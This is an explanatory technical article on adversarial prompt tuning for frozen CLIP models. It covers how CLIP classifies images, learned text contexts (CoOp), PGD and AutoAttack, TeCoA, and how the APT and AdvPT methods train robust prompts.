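# Learning adversarially robust text prompts for frozen CLIP models

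## What are a text prompt, a learned context and an adversarial image in CLIP?

Adversarial prompt tuning is a family of methods for making CLIP, a widely used image-recognition model, harder to fool. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each possible class, and an attacker can make it choose the wrong text with barely visible changes to the pixels. Most defences retrain the network that processes the images. Adversarial prompt tuning keeps CLIP's weights fixed and uses attacked images to learn a few vectors that replace the words around each class name. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also uses the name for tuning visual prompts, which are learned additions on the image side. Only the text version leaves the path from pixels to image vector unchanged.

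The approach joins two older techniques, prompt learning and adversarial training. Both build on the way CLIP classifies.

### How CLIP classifies an image

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. The model consists of two networks. An image encoder (a convolutional ResNet or a Vision Transformer, depending on the version) maps an image to a vector, called an embedding, and a text encoder (a Transformer) maps a text to an embedding of the same length. Each training step compared every image in a batch of 32,768 pairs with every text in the batch, then adjusted both encoders to raise the cosine similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the mismatched pairs. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they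 point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

This training does not fix a list of classes. To sort pictures into cats, dogs and cars, a user writes one text for each class, runs the texts through the text encoder, and picks the class whose embedding is closest in angle to the image's embedding. CLIP matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet this way, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training pictures.

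Write $f$ for the embedding of image $x$, and $w_i$ for the embedding of the text for class $i$ out of $K$ classes. CLIP's probability for class $i$ is then

$$p(y=i\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\cos(w_i,f)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(\cos(w_j,f)/\tau)}$$

The function on the right is a softmax, which turns any set of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the softmax separates the scores. CLIP learned $\tau$ during training, starting from 0.07. Radford and colleagues capped $1/\tau$, the factor that multiplies the cosines, at 100, so $\tau$ could not fall below 0.01.

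Suppose a picture of a cat has a cosine similarity of 0.28 with the text for "cat", 0.25 with "dog" and 0.20 with "car". At $\tau=0.01$ the scores (or logits) are 28, 25 and 20, and the softmax gives cat 95.2%, dog 4.7% and car 0.03%. At $\tau=0.07$ the same cosines give about 51%, 33% and 16%. The temperature changes the confidence but not the ranking. Now suppose a small change to the pixels lowers the cosine for "cat" to 0.26 and raises the one for "dog" to 0.27. At $\tau=0.01$ the classifier now wrongly predicts dog, with 73%, although neither similarity changed by more than 0.02.

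### From templates to learned contexts

The fixed words around a class name are the template. The template "a photo of a [CLASS]" turns a thousand class names into a thousand texts, and CLIP encodes each text as a vector $w_i$. These vectors don't depend on the image, so the user computes them once and keeps them as the weights of a linear classifier. Changing the template changes all the weights.

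*Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of how much a prompt's wording affects accuracy. On Caltech101, a set of images of everyday objects, adding "a" before the class name raised accuracy by more than 5 points. Adding "satellite" to the template helped with satellite pictures, and adding "texture" helped with textures. Finding such wordings takes trial and error on labelled images, and nobody can tell whether a better one remains.

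Their alternative, CoOp (short for Context Optimization), starts from the way text enters the encoder. CLIP first splits a text into tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152, then looks up a word embedding of 512 numbers for each token, and only then runs the Transformer. The Transformer therefore accepts any vector of 512 numbers, whether or not a word corresponds to it. CoOp puts $M$ free vectors where the template's words would stand:

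$$t_i=[V]_1[V]_2\ldots[V]_M[\text{CLASS}_i]$$

Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p(y\mid x)$ for the correct class $y$, on a few labelled images per class. The gradient passes back through the frozen text encoder to the context vectors, which are the only parameters that training updates. With $M=16$, the paper's default, one context for the whole dataset has 8,192 parameters.

CoOp learns either a unified context, which is one sequence of vectors shared by all classes, or a class-specific context, which gives each class its own sequence and so multiplies the number of parameters by the number of classes. Unified contexts did better on average. Class-specific contexts did better on car models, flowers, aircraft, textures and satellite images, mostly when there was more training data, but they usually did worse with fewer than 8 images per class. They also provide no context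 for a class that was absent from training. *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) found that even CoOp's unified contexts transfer poorly to new classes of the same dataset.

Zhou and colleagues measured clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. With 16 labelled images per class (16-shot training), CoOp beat the hand-written templates by about 15 points on average over eleven datasets. The gain exceeded 45 points on satellite images but was 4.8 points on ImageNet (from 58.2% to 63.0%), and there was little or none on pets and food. With so few labelled images, training a small number of prompt parameters worked better than fine-tuning the whole image encoder, which reduced ImageNet accuracy to 18.3%.

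Zhou and colleagues' eleven datasets have since become the usual test bed, for adversarial work as well.

| Dataset | What the images show | Classes | Test images | Hand-written template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | objects and animals of all kinds | 1,000 | 50,000 | a photo of a [CLASS]. |
| Caltech101 | everyday objects | 100 | 2,465 | a photo of a [CLASS]. |
| OxfordPets | breeds of cat and dog | 37 | 3,669 | a photo of a [CLASS], a type of pet. |
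| StanfordCars | car models | 196 | 8,041 | a photo of a [CLASS]. |
| Flowers102 | flower species | 102 | 2,463 | a photo of a [CLASS], a type of flower. |
| Food101 | dishes | 101 | 30,300 | a photo of [CLASS], a type of food. |
| FGVCAircraft | aircraft models | 100 | 3,333 | a photo of a [CLASS], a type of aircraft. |
| SUN397 | indoor and outdoor scenes | 397 | 19,850 | a photo of a [CLASS]. |
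| DTD | textures ("bubbly", "dotted") | 47 | 1,692 | [CLASS] texture. |
| EuroSAT | land use seen from a satellite | 10 | 8,100 | a centered satellite photo of [CLASS]. |
| UCF101 | human actions, one frame per video | 101 | 3,783 | a photo of a person doing [CLASS]. |

An average over these datasets gives EuroSAT, which has ten classes, the same weight as ImageNet, which has a thousand, so a large gain on one narrow dataset can account for much of the average gain.

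### Adversarial images and how attackers find them

An adversarial image is a copy of an ordinary image with a small, deliberate change that makes the model choose a wrong class. Nearly all work on CLIP follows *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) in defining "small" to mean that no single pixel value moves by more than a budget $\varepsilon$. Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so $\varepsilon=1/255$ allows a change of one level and $4/255$ a change of four. The limit applies to each value separately, so in a CLIP input of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, the attacker may change all 150,528 values at once, each in whichever direction most misleads the model.

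To find those directions the attacker uses the same machinery that trains networks, turned around. Training computes how the loss changes with the weights and moves the weights to lower it; an attack computes how the loss changes with the pixels and moves the pixels to raise it. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the most common attack, repeats the step

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)},y)\big)\right)$$

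Here $L$ is the loss for the correct class $y$, and $\nabla_x L$ is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function makes every pixel value move up or down by the full step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ then clips any value that differs from the original image by more than $\varepsilon$ back to that limit. The number of steps usually follows the name, so PGD-10 takes ten steps. *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) used three steps for training and a hundred for testing, with $\varepsilon$ set to 1/255 and 4/255.

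Naming PGD and its number of steps does not fully specify an attack, because the loss can differ. In CLIP the usual loss includes the class texts, so the attacker has to choose a wording for them (the attack prompt), which may differ from the wording the deployed model uses (the inference prompt). *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) runs PGD without text, using a loss that measures how far the attacked image's embedding has moved from that of the clean image. An image embedding can move a long way without getting closer to a wrong class.

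Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It is an upper limit on the model's true robustness, since a failed attack may have missed a perturbation that exists. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two common reasons PGD misses such perturbations. Its fixed step size suits some models and not others, and its cross-entropy loss can cause the gradient to vanish. When a model is almost certain of the correct class, the gradient shrinks towards zero and the computer may round it to exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all logits by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any of the model's decisions.

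AutoAttack, their remedy, runs four attacks with no settings for the user to tune, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all of them. Two are versions of PGD that adapt their own step size. The first keeps the cross-entropy loss; the second uses a targeted variant, aimed at particular wrong classes, of a loss that Croce and Hein call the difference of logits ratio. For an image that the model still classifies correctly, let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the three largest logits in falling order. The loss is then

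$$-\frac{a-b}{a-c}$$

and the attack pushes it up towards 0, where the runner-up class draws level with the correct one. Dividing by a gap between logits cancels their scale. In the cat example the value is $-3/8=-0.375$ at $\tau=0.01$, and it is $-0.375$ at $\tau=0.07$ too. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the model, so vanishing gradients cannot stop it. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases the robust accuracy came out below the published figure, for 13 models by more than 10 points.

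For CLIP, the difference between attacks can be even larger. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested ordinary CLIP on sixteen datasets, ten of which are in the table above. Clean accuracy averaged 59.98%. At a budget of 1/255, robust accuracy averaged 17.38% under PGD-10 and 1.74% under AutoAttack. The gap was wider on PCAM, a set of medical images, where PGD-10 lowered accuracy only from 53.40% to 51.61% but AutoAttack lowered it to 0.16%. The paper doesn't explain the drop, but one possible cause is CLIP's temperature, which rescales the logits. A figure of "17% robust accuracy" for ordinary CLIP therefore means very little unless the attack is named. The same is true of any reported gain over that figure.

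### Adversarial training and TeCoA

The standard defence puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues stated it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

The inner part maximizes the loss over perturbations $\delta$ within the budget, using the current weights $\theta$. The outer part adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average loss on those perturbed images over the training data. In practice, a few steps of PGD approximate the inner maximum, and training alternates between attacking a batch with the current model and updating the weights. Every PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, which makes the method slow. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, one pass over the training set took 234 seconds on clean images and 551 seconds with attacks.

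Adversarial training with ordinary class labels can make CLIP's image encoder robust on the training classes while its embeddings stop matching those of the text encoder, and CLIP then no longer recognises classes from their names alone. TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which Mao and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, keeps the texts in the loss. It attacks each training image, then updates the image encoder to move the attacked image's embedding towards the text embedding of the correct class and away from the others. The text encoder stays frozen. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of such defences, attributes the method's success on unseen datasets to this preserved match between images and texts. Mao and colleagues reported an average gain of more than 31 points in robust accuracy over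 ImageNet and 15 further datasets. Wang and colleagues, who trained TeCoA on the smaller TinyImageNet, measured much smaller gains. Robust accuracy rose from 17.38% to 26.96% under PGD-10 and from 1.74% to 10.33% under AutoAttack, while average clean accuracy fell by 13 points.

Papers that name TeCoA do not all use the same weights. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), the original recipe used a two-step PGD attack at 1/255 for ten passes over the data, and later work switched to ten steps, two passes and a different optimiser. *Robust CLIP* (2024) reports that a retrained TeCoA clearly beats the original checkpoint on ImageNet and on other datasets. It also proposes an alternative, FARE, which needs no labels or texts. FARE trains the image encoder to give an attacked image the same embedding that the original CLIP gives the clean image. On other datasets, FARE's clean accuracy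 stays close to the original CLIP's, but FARE is slightly less robust than TeCoA.

In both TeCoA and FARE, $\theta$ denotes the image encoder's weights. APT and AdvPT, the two founding methods of adversarial prompt tuning, freeze these weights and train CoOp's context vectors instead. A frozen encoder can still be robust. For example, Li and colleagues, who devised APT, ran their main experiments on an image encoder trained with TeCoA, so the model had some robustness before prompt tuning.

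## How can changing only the text make image classification more robust?

Prompt tuning doesn't change the image encoder, so a given image, attacked or not, has the same embedding before and after tuning. Tuning the text instead moves the boundaries between classes. An attack succeeds only if it pushes an image's embedding across one of these boundaries, so placing them better can allow some attacked images to be classified correctly.

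### The text vectors as a linear classifier

Let $e$ be the image's embedding rescaled to length 1 (its feature), and rescale each class's text embedding $w_i$ in the same way. The cosine similarity between image and text is then the dot product $w_i\cdot e$. The text vectors act as the weights of a linear classifier which, as Radford and colleagues note, has no bias term (a constant added to a class's score). With $v$ for the context vectors and $g$ for the frozen text encoder, the weights are

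$$w_i(v)=\frac{g(v,[\text{CLASS}_i])}{\|g(v,[\text{CLASS}_i])\|}$$

Training changes $v$ and nothing else, and $v$ affects the prediction only through these $K$ vectors.

The model scores class $y$ above class $j$ when $(w_y-w_j)\cdot e>0$, so the boundary between them is the set of features where this product is zero. This boundary is a flat surface that passes through the origin because there is no bias, and it lies halfway between the two text vectors because both have length 1. A new context can tilt the surface but cannot move it off the origin.

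TeCoA changes $e$ instead. A theorem in *Robust CLIP* shows that if an image's embedding moves by a distance $d$, its cosine similarity with any text changes by at most $2d$ divided by the embedding's length. The context does not affect $d$, but an encoder that keeps $d$ small under attack limits the damage for every possible text, including texts for new classes.

### How far an attack has to push the feature

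Li and colleagues support APT with experiments and not with a proof, but a short derivation illustrates what a context can and cannot do. Suppose that no perturbation within the budget moves the feature of image $x$ by more than $r$:

$$r=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|e(x+\delta)-e(x)\|$$

Let $e'$ be the feature of the attacked image. Its score difference between $y$ and $j$ splits into the clean difference and the part that the attack contributes:

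$$(w_y-w_j)\cdot e'=(w_y-w_j)\cdot e+(w_y-w_j)\cdot(e'-e)$$

A dot product can never fall below minus the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the attack lowers the difference by at most $r\|w_y-w_j\|$. Class $y$ therefore holds against $j$ whenever

$$(w_y-w_j)\cdot e> r\,\|w_y-w_j\|$$

Dividing both sides by $\|w_y-w_j\|$ turns the left side into the distance from the clean feature to the boundary. The image is safe if this distance exceeds $r$ for every wrong class $j$. The text vectors determine the distance but not $r$, which depends only on the image, the budget and the encoder.

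*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) proved essentially this condition for any linear layer on top of a frozen network. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gave an older and more general guarantee. If an attacker can change a linear classifier's inputs freely, that bound is exact, meaning that a change of that size does flip the decision. An attacker of CLIP can change the classifier's inputs, which are the encoder's features, only by changing the pixels.

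The safe distance is the gap between two cosine similarities divided by the distance between the two text vectors. The cat picture from the previous section has a cosine of 0.28 with "cat" and 0.25 with "dog". If the two text vectors have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, then $\|w_y-w_j\|=\sqrt{2-1.6}\approx0.63$, and the safe distance is $0.03/0.63\approx0.047$. If a new context doubled the length of $w_y-w_j$ without changing its direction, the gap would double to 0.06 and the model would become more confident, but the boundary would not move and the safe distance would still be 0.047. CLIP's gaps are usually smaller than in this example. *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (2022) measured the gap between the correct text and the best wrong one and found a median of 0.005, with many images close to zero on either side. If the text vectors again have a cosine of 0.8, a gap of 0.005 gives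 a safe distance of only 0.008.

An image can fail the condition and still be robust, because the condition assumes that the attacker can push the feature by $r$ in any direction. Nern and colleagues measured how often this happens. They fitted linear layers to adversarially trained encoders, checked the condition for each test image, and then attacked the images. The attacks failed on every image that met the condition, but also on many that didn't. With an encoder trained on the CIFAR-100 image set and tested on the related CIFAR-10, 13.4% of images met the condition and 42.2% were robust.

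An attacker may be able to move a real encoder's image features far in some directions and very little in others. A feature that moves parallel to a decision boundary gets no closer to crossing it. A prompt context can therefore improve robustness without moving the boundary further from the clean feature, by tilting the boundary so that it runs parallel to the directions in which the attacker can move the feature furthest.

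### An example in two dimensions

A made-up two-dimensional example shows the effect of moving the boundary. Each feature is a point on a circle, described by a single angle. All cat images lie at 40° and all dog images at 80°. One context puts the text vector for "cat" at 20° and the one for "dog" at 80°. The boundary lies halfway between them, at 50°, so the model classifies all clean images correctly.

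Suppose an attack can rotate any feature by 15° towards the other class. The cat features move to 55°, which is past the boundary, so the model classifies them as dogs. The dog features move to 65° and are still classified as dogs. A different context, with text vectors at 30° and 90°, puts the boundary at 60°, so the model classifies both classes correctly under the same attack, with a margin of 5°.

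| Text vectors (cat, dog) | Boundary | Attacked cats, at 55° | Attacked dogs, at 65° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20°, 80° | 50° | taken for dogs | correct |
| 30°, 90° | 60° | correct | correct |
| 40°, 100° | 70° | correct | taken for cats |

All three contexts classify every clean image correctly, so clean accuracy can't identify the robust one. Matching a text vector as closely as possible to its own images doesn't help either. The "dog" vector lies exactly on the dogs in the first row, and the "cat" vector lies exactly on the cats in the last row, but both contexts fail under attack. In the row with the robust context, neither vector matches its images.

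In the same example, a rotation of 15° moves a point on a circle of radius 1 by about 0.26. The cats lie 0.17 from the boundary at 50° and 0.34 from the one at 60°, so only the boundary at 60° meets the formula's condition. For that boundary, the formula guarantees safety up to a rotation of 19.7°. This is slightly less than the true limit of 20° because the shortest line to the boundary cuts across the inside of the circle, where no feature can lie.

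No boundary protects both classes against a rotation above 20°. A 25° rotation, for example, takes cats to 65° and dogs to 55°, so the boundary would have to be above 65° to protect the cats and below 55° to protect the dogs. The same limit applies in any number of dimensions. If an attacker can give a cat picture and a dog picture the same feature, any classifier that uses only the feature must give both pictures the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong.

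Moving the boundary can also reduce accuracy on clean images. If a few of the dog images lay at 55°, moving the boundary from 50° to 60° would cause them to be misclassified even without an attack.

The result in the example depends on how far the attack can rotate the encoder's features, and Li and colleagues report that APT fails without a robust encoder. However, adversarial training does not make an encoder equally stable on all images. Nern and colleagues took an encoder adversarially trained on ImageNet and averaged the largest push they could find for each image. The average was 1.27 on ImageNet, 2.75 on outdoor scenes, and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. (These features are not rescaled to length 1, so the numbers can exceed 2.) Linear layers on this encoder had 91.2% accuracy on clean scenes and 87% on clean clothing images. Under attack, accuracy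 fell to 85.3% on the scenes and zero on the clothing. The layers were trained without attacks, so a better boundary might have saved some of the clothing images, but probably not many, because the average push was more than forty times as large as on ImageNet.

*Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023) gives similar evidence for linear layers that were trained on attacked images. With a robust encoder, most of such a layer's robustness came from the encoder, and the layer's own adversarial training added little.

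### Which text vectors a context can reach

In the two-dimensional example, the text vectors can point anywhere. A learned context has less freedom because the frozen text encoder must produce every text vector from an input that still contains the class name. A unified context is more restricted still, because all classes share the same $v$. Changing $v$ to move the "cat" vector also moves the "dog" vector, unless the encoder happens to leave "dog" where it was.

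A small change $\Delta v$ in the context moves the text vector of class $i$ by approximately $J_i\,\Delta v$, where the matrix $J_i$ depends on the class name and the frozen weights. If the change added the same vector to every class, the differences $w_y-w_j$ would stay the same, and only the rescaling to length 1 could alter a prediction. A unified context is therefore useful to the extent that changing it moves the text vectors of different classes differently.

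Counting parameters gives a rough idea of the restriction. In the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, each text vector has 512 numbers, so the classifier for ImageNet's thousand classes has 512,000 weights. A unified context of 16 vectors has only 8,192 parameters, so it can't produce most arrangements of the thousand text vectors. EuroSAT has ten classes and therefore 5,120 weights, fewer than the context has parameters, so only the frozen text encoder limits the possible arrangements. A class-specific context adjusts each text vector separately. Li and colleagues found that lengthening a unified context made it more robust, while lengthening a class-specific one did not, which fits the idea that the unified context has too few parameters.

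CLIP's text vectors also tend to lie close together. *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found high cosine similarities between the text vectors for the CIFAR-100 classes, whatever the wording of the prompt, and even between those for random sentences from Wikipedia. *When Text and Images Don't Mix* (2024) found that the text vectors for the ten CIFAR-10 classes were more similar to the text vectors for unrelated ImageNet class names than to the vectors for the images they describe.

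It is unclear how much this clustering hurts. *Language-Driven Anchors* attributes slow adversarial training of image encoders to it, and suggests that it may explain TeCoA's weakness against strong attacks. But with a frozen encoder, any component the text vectors share cancels out in $w_y-w_j$, and the distance to the boundary depends on the direction of that difference, not its length. When two text vectors are close together, moving one of them slightly sideways can turn the boundary by a large angle. Both papers also tested texts made of words, while a learned context need not correspond to any words.

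Other methods avoid the text encoder's restrictions by changing the weights directly. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Task Residual for Tuning Vision-Language Models*, keep the text vectors from a template and add a learned correction. Linear probing drops the text and learns all the weights from labelled images. If attacks are included in training, it learns the same kind of classifier as APT, but without the text encoder's constraints. *CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia* (2024) points out that a linear layer is limited to the classes it was trained on. A unified context can still produce a text vector for any class name.

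### Six prompts under attack

Before training any context, Li and colleagues tested whether the wording of a prompt affects robustness. They wrote four prompts by hand and made two more from random letters and random digits. They then tried every pairing of an inference prompt and an attack prompt from these six, for 36 combinations. The image encoder was a ViT-B/32 with TeCoA weights, the attack was PGD-100, and they averaged the results over the eleven datasets. The paper does not state the perturbation budget for this test, but the figures match the 10.3% that hand-written templates reach at 4/255 in its main experiments.

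The table shows robust accuracy in percent, with the lowest value in each row in bold.

| Inference prompt | Attack: class name only | Attack: "a photo of a" | Attack: "an image of a" | Attack: "this is a photo of a" | Attack: random letters | Attack: random digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLASS] | **9.97** | 10.47 | 10.53 | 10.62 | 12.18 | 11.25 |
| a photo of a [CLASS] | 11.32 | **10.40** | 10.59 | 10.67 | 13.61 | 12.56 |
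| an image of a [CLASS] | 11.16 | 10.47 | **10.42** | 10.71 | 13.40 | 12.36 |
| this is a photo of a [CLASS] | 11.45 | **10.55** | 10.70 | 10.61 | 13.81 | 12.61 |
| nsek ljsd iofw enjk [CLASS] | 9.52 | 9.72 | 9.73 | 9.77 | **8.53** | 9.59 |
| 9765 2346 1231 0897 [CLASS] | 9.89 | 10.16 | 10.16 | 10.23 | 11.07 | **9.40** |

The bold values give each inference prompt's worst case, which ranges from 8.53% with random letters to 10.55% with "this is a photo of a". Li and colleagues concluded that robustness depends on the inference prompt and that training might find a better one. The evidence that training would help is thin. The three prompts that contain a normal phrase lie within 0.15 points of one another, and the best of them beats the bare class name by only 0.58 points. Most of the range comes from nonsense prompts lowering accuracy. The grid also omits clean accuracy. A model that misclassifies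 an image before the attack cannot be robust on it, so random letters may have produced a worse classifier without making its boundaries easier to cross. The experiment shows that text alone can change robust accuracy on a fixed encoder, but not how large the change could be, because it tests only six prompts, all written without regard to attacks.

The attack prompt made a bigger difference. In five of the six rows the attack was strongest when it used the same prompt as the model, and in the remaining row, "this is a photo of a", it came within 0.06 points of the strongest. The gradient explains why a mismatch weakens the attack. If $w'_i$ are the text vectors of the attack prompt and $p'_i$ the probabilities they give, the gradient of the loss with respect to the feature is

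$$\nabla_e L=\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{i}p'_i\,(w'_i-w'_y)$$

PGD thus searches for an image change that moves the feature away from the attack prompt's vector for the correct class and towards its vectors for the most likely wrong classes. If the deployed model's boundaries are oriented differently, part of that movement runs parallel to them and doesn't help cross them. The three normal phrases presumably produce similar boundaries, since attacks made with one of them lost at most 0.29 points when used against another. Attacks made with random letters lost about 3 points against all three.

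Those 3 points exceed the gap between the best and worst inference prompts. Someone who tested "this is a photo of a" with the random-letter attack would measure 13.81% and might think the prompt is more robust than it is.

The error would be larger still for learned contexts. Li and colleagues took unified contexts trained with APT on all the training data and attacked them with each of the six prompts. Robust accuracy was between 35.3% and 37.9%, compared with 24.8% when the attack used the learned context itself. An attacker without the learned vectors is therefore at a substantial disadvantage, but a defence should not rely on keeping them secret. In their main evaluations, Li and colleagues use the deployed prompt for the attack.

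## How do APT and AdvPT learn their contexts?

APT and AdvPT both keep CoOp's prompt and its cross-entropy loss, but they train the context on attacked images instead of clean ones. *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which builds on APT, identifies the timing of the attacks as the key difference between the two. APT generates new attacks against the current context at every training step. AdvPT generates all its attacks once, before training starts, so it needs much less computation on the image side.

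### APT: attack the current context, then update it

APT's prompt for class $i$ is

$$t_i=[V]_{1,i}[V]_{2,i}\ldots[V]_{M,i}[\text{CLASS}_i]$$

with $M=16$ by default. The second index applies only to class-specific contexts, and a unified context drops it. Li and colleagues also tried putting the class name at the front or in the middle. With 16 images per class and a budget of 4/255, the unified context's robust accuracy was 20.04% with the name in front, 20.16% in the middle and 20.19% at the end. The class-specific context varied just as little, so they kept the name at the end.

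One training step takes a batch of 32 labelled images and proceeds as follows:

1. The text encoder turns the current context $v$ and the $K$ class names into $K$ text vectors.
2. The attack adds a random number between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ to every pixel value.
3. PGD then takes three steps of size $2\varepsilon/3$. In each one, the image encoder embeds the attacked images, the loss compares them with the text vectors, and the gradient passes back through the image encoder to the pixels.
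4. The image encoder embeds the finished attacked images, and the cross-entropy loss compares them with the same text vectors.
5. The gradient of this loss passes back through the text encoder to $v$, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates $v$ and nothing else.

The objective is the nested problem of adversarial training, with the context in place of the network's weights:

$$\min_{v}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta,v,y)\right]$$

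Step 3 approximates the inner maximum, and step 5 lowers the outer average. Step 5 treats the perturbation $\delta$ as a constant, although the attack computed it from $v$. Mądry and colleagues justified this shortcut for an exact inner maximum, but three steps of PGD only approximate that maximum.

The attack's three steps of $2\varepsilon/3$ add up to $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the permitted range, so it can reach either end of the range from any random start. At $\varepsilon = 4/255$, each step is about 2.67/255, the value in the example command of the official code, TreeLLi's *APT* repository on GitHub. The test attack takes a hundred smaller steps of $\varepsilon/4$ each.

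The paper's pseudo-code for the attack swaps the minimum and the maximum in the step that should clip pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. It gives $\min(0,\max(x+\delta,1))$, which is 0 for every input, so a literal implementation would turn every image black.

The learning rate starts at 0.002 and falls along a cosine curve. On most datasets, Li and colleagues trained for 50 passes over the data with one image per class, 100 passes with four, and 200 passes with sixteen or with the full training set. On ImageNet they used 20 to 50 passes and at most 100 images per class, because they lacked the computing power for more. Sixteen-shot training still takes 25,000 updates of the context on ImageNet, compared with 1,000 on EuroSAT, which has ten classes. They always evaluated the final context.

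The image encoder's TeCoA weights depend on the budget. For tuning at 4/255, the repository loads a checkpoint labelled with that budget. With hand-written templates, clean accuracy averages 45.2% in the experiments at 1/255 and 33.0% in those at 4/255. Clean accuracy involves no attack, so the encoders must differ, and comparing results across the two budgets means comparing different encoders as well as different attack strengths.

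### What one update does to the text vectors

The gradient in step 5 shows how an attacked image changes the context. With $e'$ for the attacked image's feature, $p_i$ for the model's probability of class $i$, and the matrix $J_i$ from the previous section (the response of text vector $w_i$ to a small change in $v$), the gradient for a unified context is

$$\nabla_v L=\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(p_i-\mathbb{1}[i=y]\big)\,J_i^{\top}e'$$

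where $\mathbb{1}[i=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. SGD moves $v$ against this gradient. Each term for a wrong class pushes that class's text vector away from the attacked feature, in proportion to the probability the model gave it, and the term for the correct class pulls its text vector closer.

In the first section's example, the model gives "dog" a probability of 73% for the attacked cat picture at $\tau=0.01$. The factors in the sum are then $-0.73$ for "cat", $+0.73$ for "dog" and almost zero for "car". For the clean picture, the factors for "cat" and "dog" are only about $-0.05$ and $+0.05$, roughly a fifteenth as large. CoOp trains on clean pictures, so it gets only a weak training signal from those the model already classifies confidently, even if a small attack would change the answer.

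In a unified context, all the terms act on the same vectors, so the update is a compromise between classes. In a class-specific context, each class's vectors receive only that class's own term. Every image that the model partly confuses with the class pushes these vectors away, but only the class's own training images pull them closer, and in one-shot training there is just one such image. Li and colleagues attribute the weak results of class-specific contexts with little data to overfitting, since there are more parameters to fit. The small number of images used to pull each class's context closer is consistent with this.

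### AdvPT: store the attacked embeddings first

AdvPT divides the work into two stages, of which only the first uses the image encoder $E$. For each training image $x_i$, Zhang and colleagues run PGD-10 at a budget of 8/255 to look for the perturbation that changes the image's embedding most:

$$\delta_i=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 8/255} D\big(E(x_i+\delta),E(x_i)\big)$$

The measure of change $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, borrowed from TRADES, an earlier method of adversarial training. KL divergence compares two probability distributions. TRADES applies it to a classifier's output probabilities, but an embedding is a list of numbers that may be negative. The paper does not spell out how it turns this list into a distribution, though the usual way is a softmax over the entries.

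It also leaves out how the attack starts. At the clean image the two embeddings are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is zero. PGD would have no direction to follow, so an implementation has to shift the pixels slightly at random before the first step. APT's cross-entropy loss doesn't have this problem, because its gradient is not generally zero at the clean image.

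The image encoder then embeds each finished attacked image, and AdvPT stores the results in the adversarial embedding bank, a matrix with one row per training image. For the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, each row has 512 numbers, compared with 150,528 pixel values in the image itself. A bank for all 1.28 million ImageNet training images would take about 2.6 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

With the bank complete, AdvPT no longer needs the image encoder for training, and Zhang and colleagues discard it. (The deployed model still needs it to process new images.) The second stage is ordinary prompt learning with stored vectors in place of images:

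$$\min_{v}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log p\big(y_i\mid E(x_i+\delta_i),v\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of training images. Each step takes a batch from the bank, runs the context and the class names through the frozen text encoder, computes the cross-entropy loss, and sends the gradient back through the text encoder to the context. All classes share the same $M=32$ context vectors. Zhang and colleagues train the context with SGD for 100 passes in batches of 32, except on ImageNet, where they use 5 passes in batches of 512. The learning rate starts at 0.005 for ViT-B/16 and 0.002 for the larger ViT-L/14, and again follows a cosine curve.

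This objective contains no inner maximum. The attack loss doesn't use text, so the perturbations depend on the encoder and the images but not on the context $v$. This makes them convenient to store, since recomputing them halfway through training would give the same bank, apart from the random start. APT can't reuse its attacks in this way, because an attack aimed at one context is weaker against another. Li and colleagues tested a version of APT that stores attacks against a fixed template and found it much less effective.

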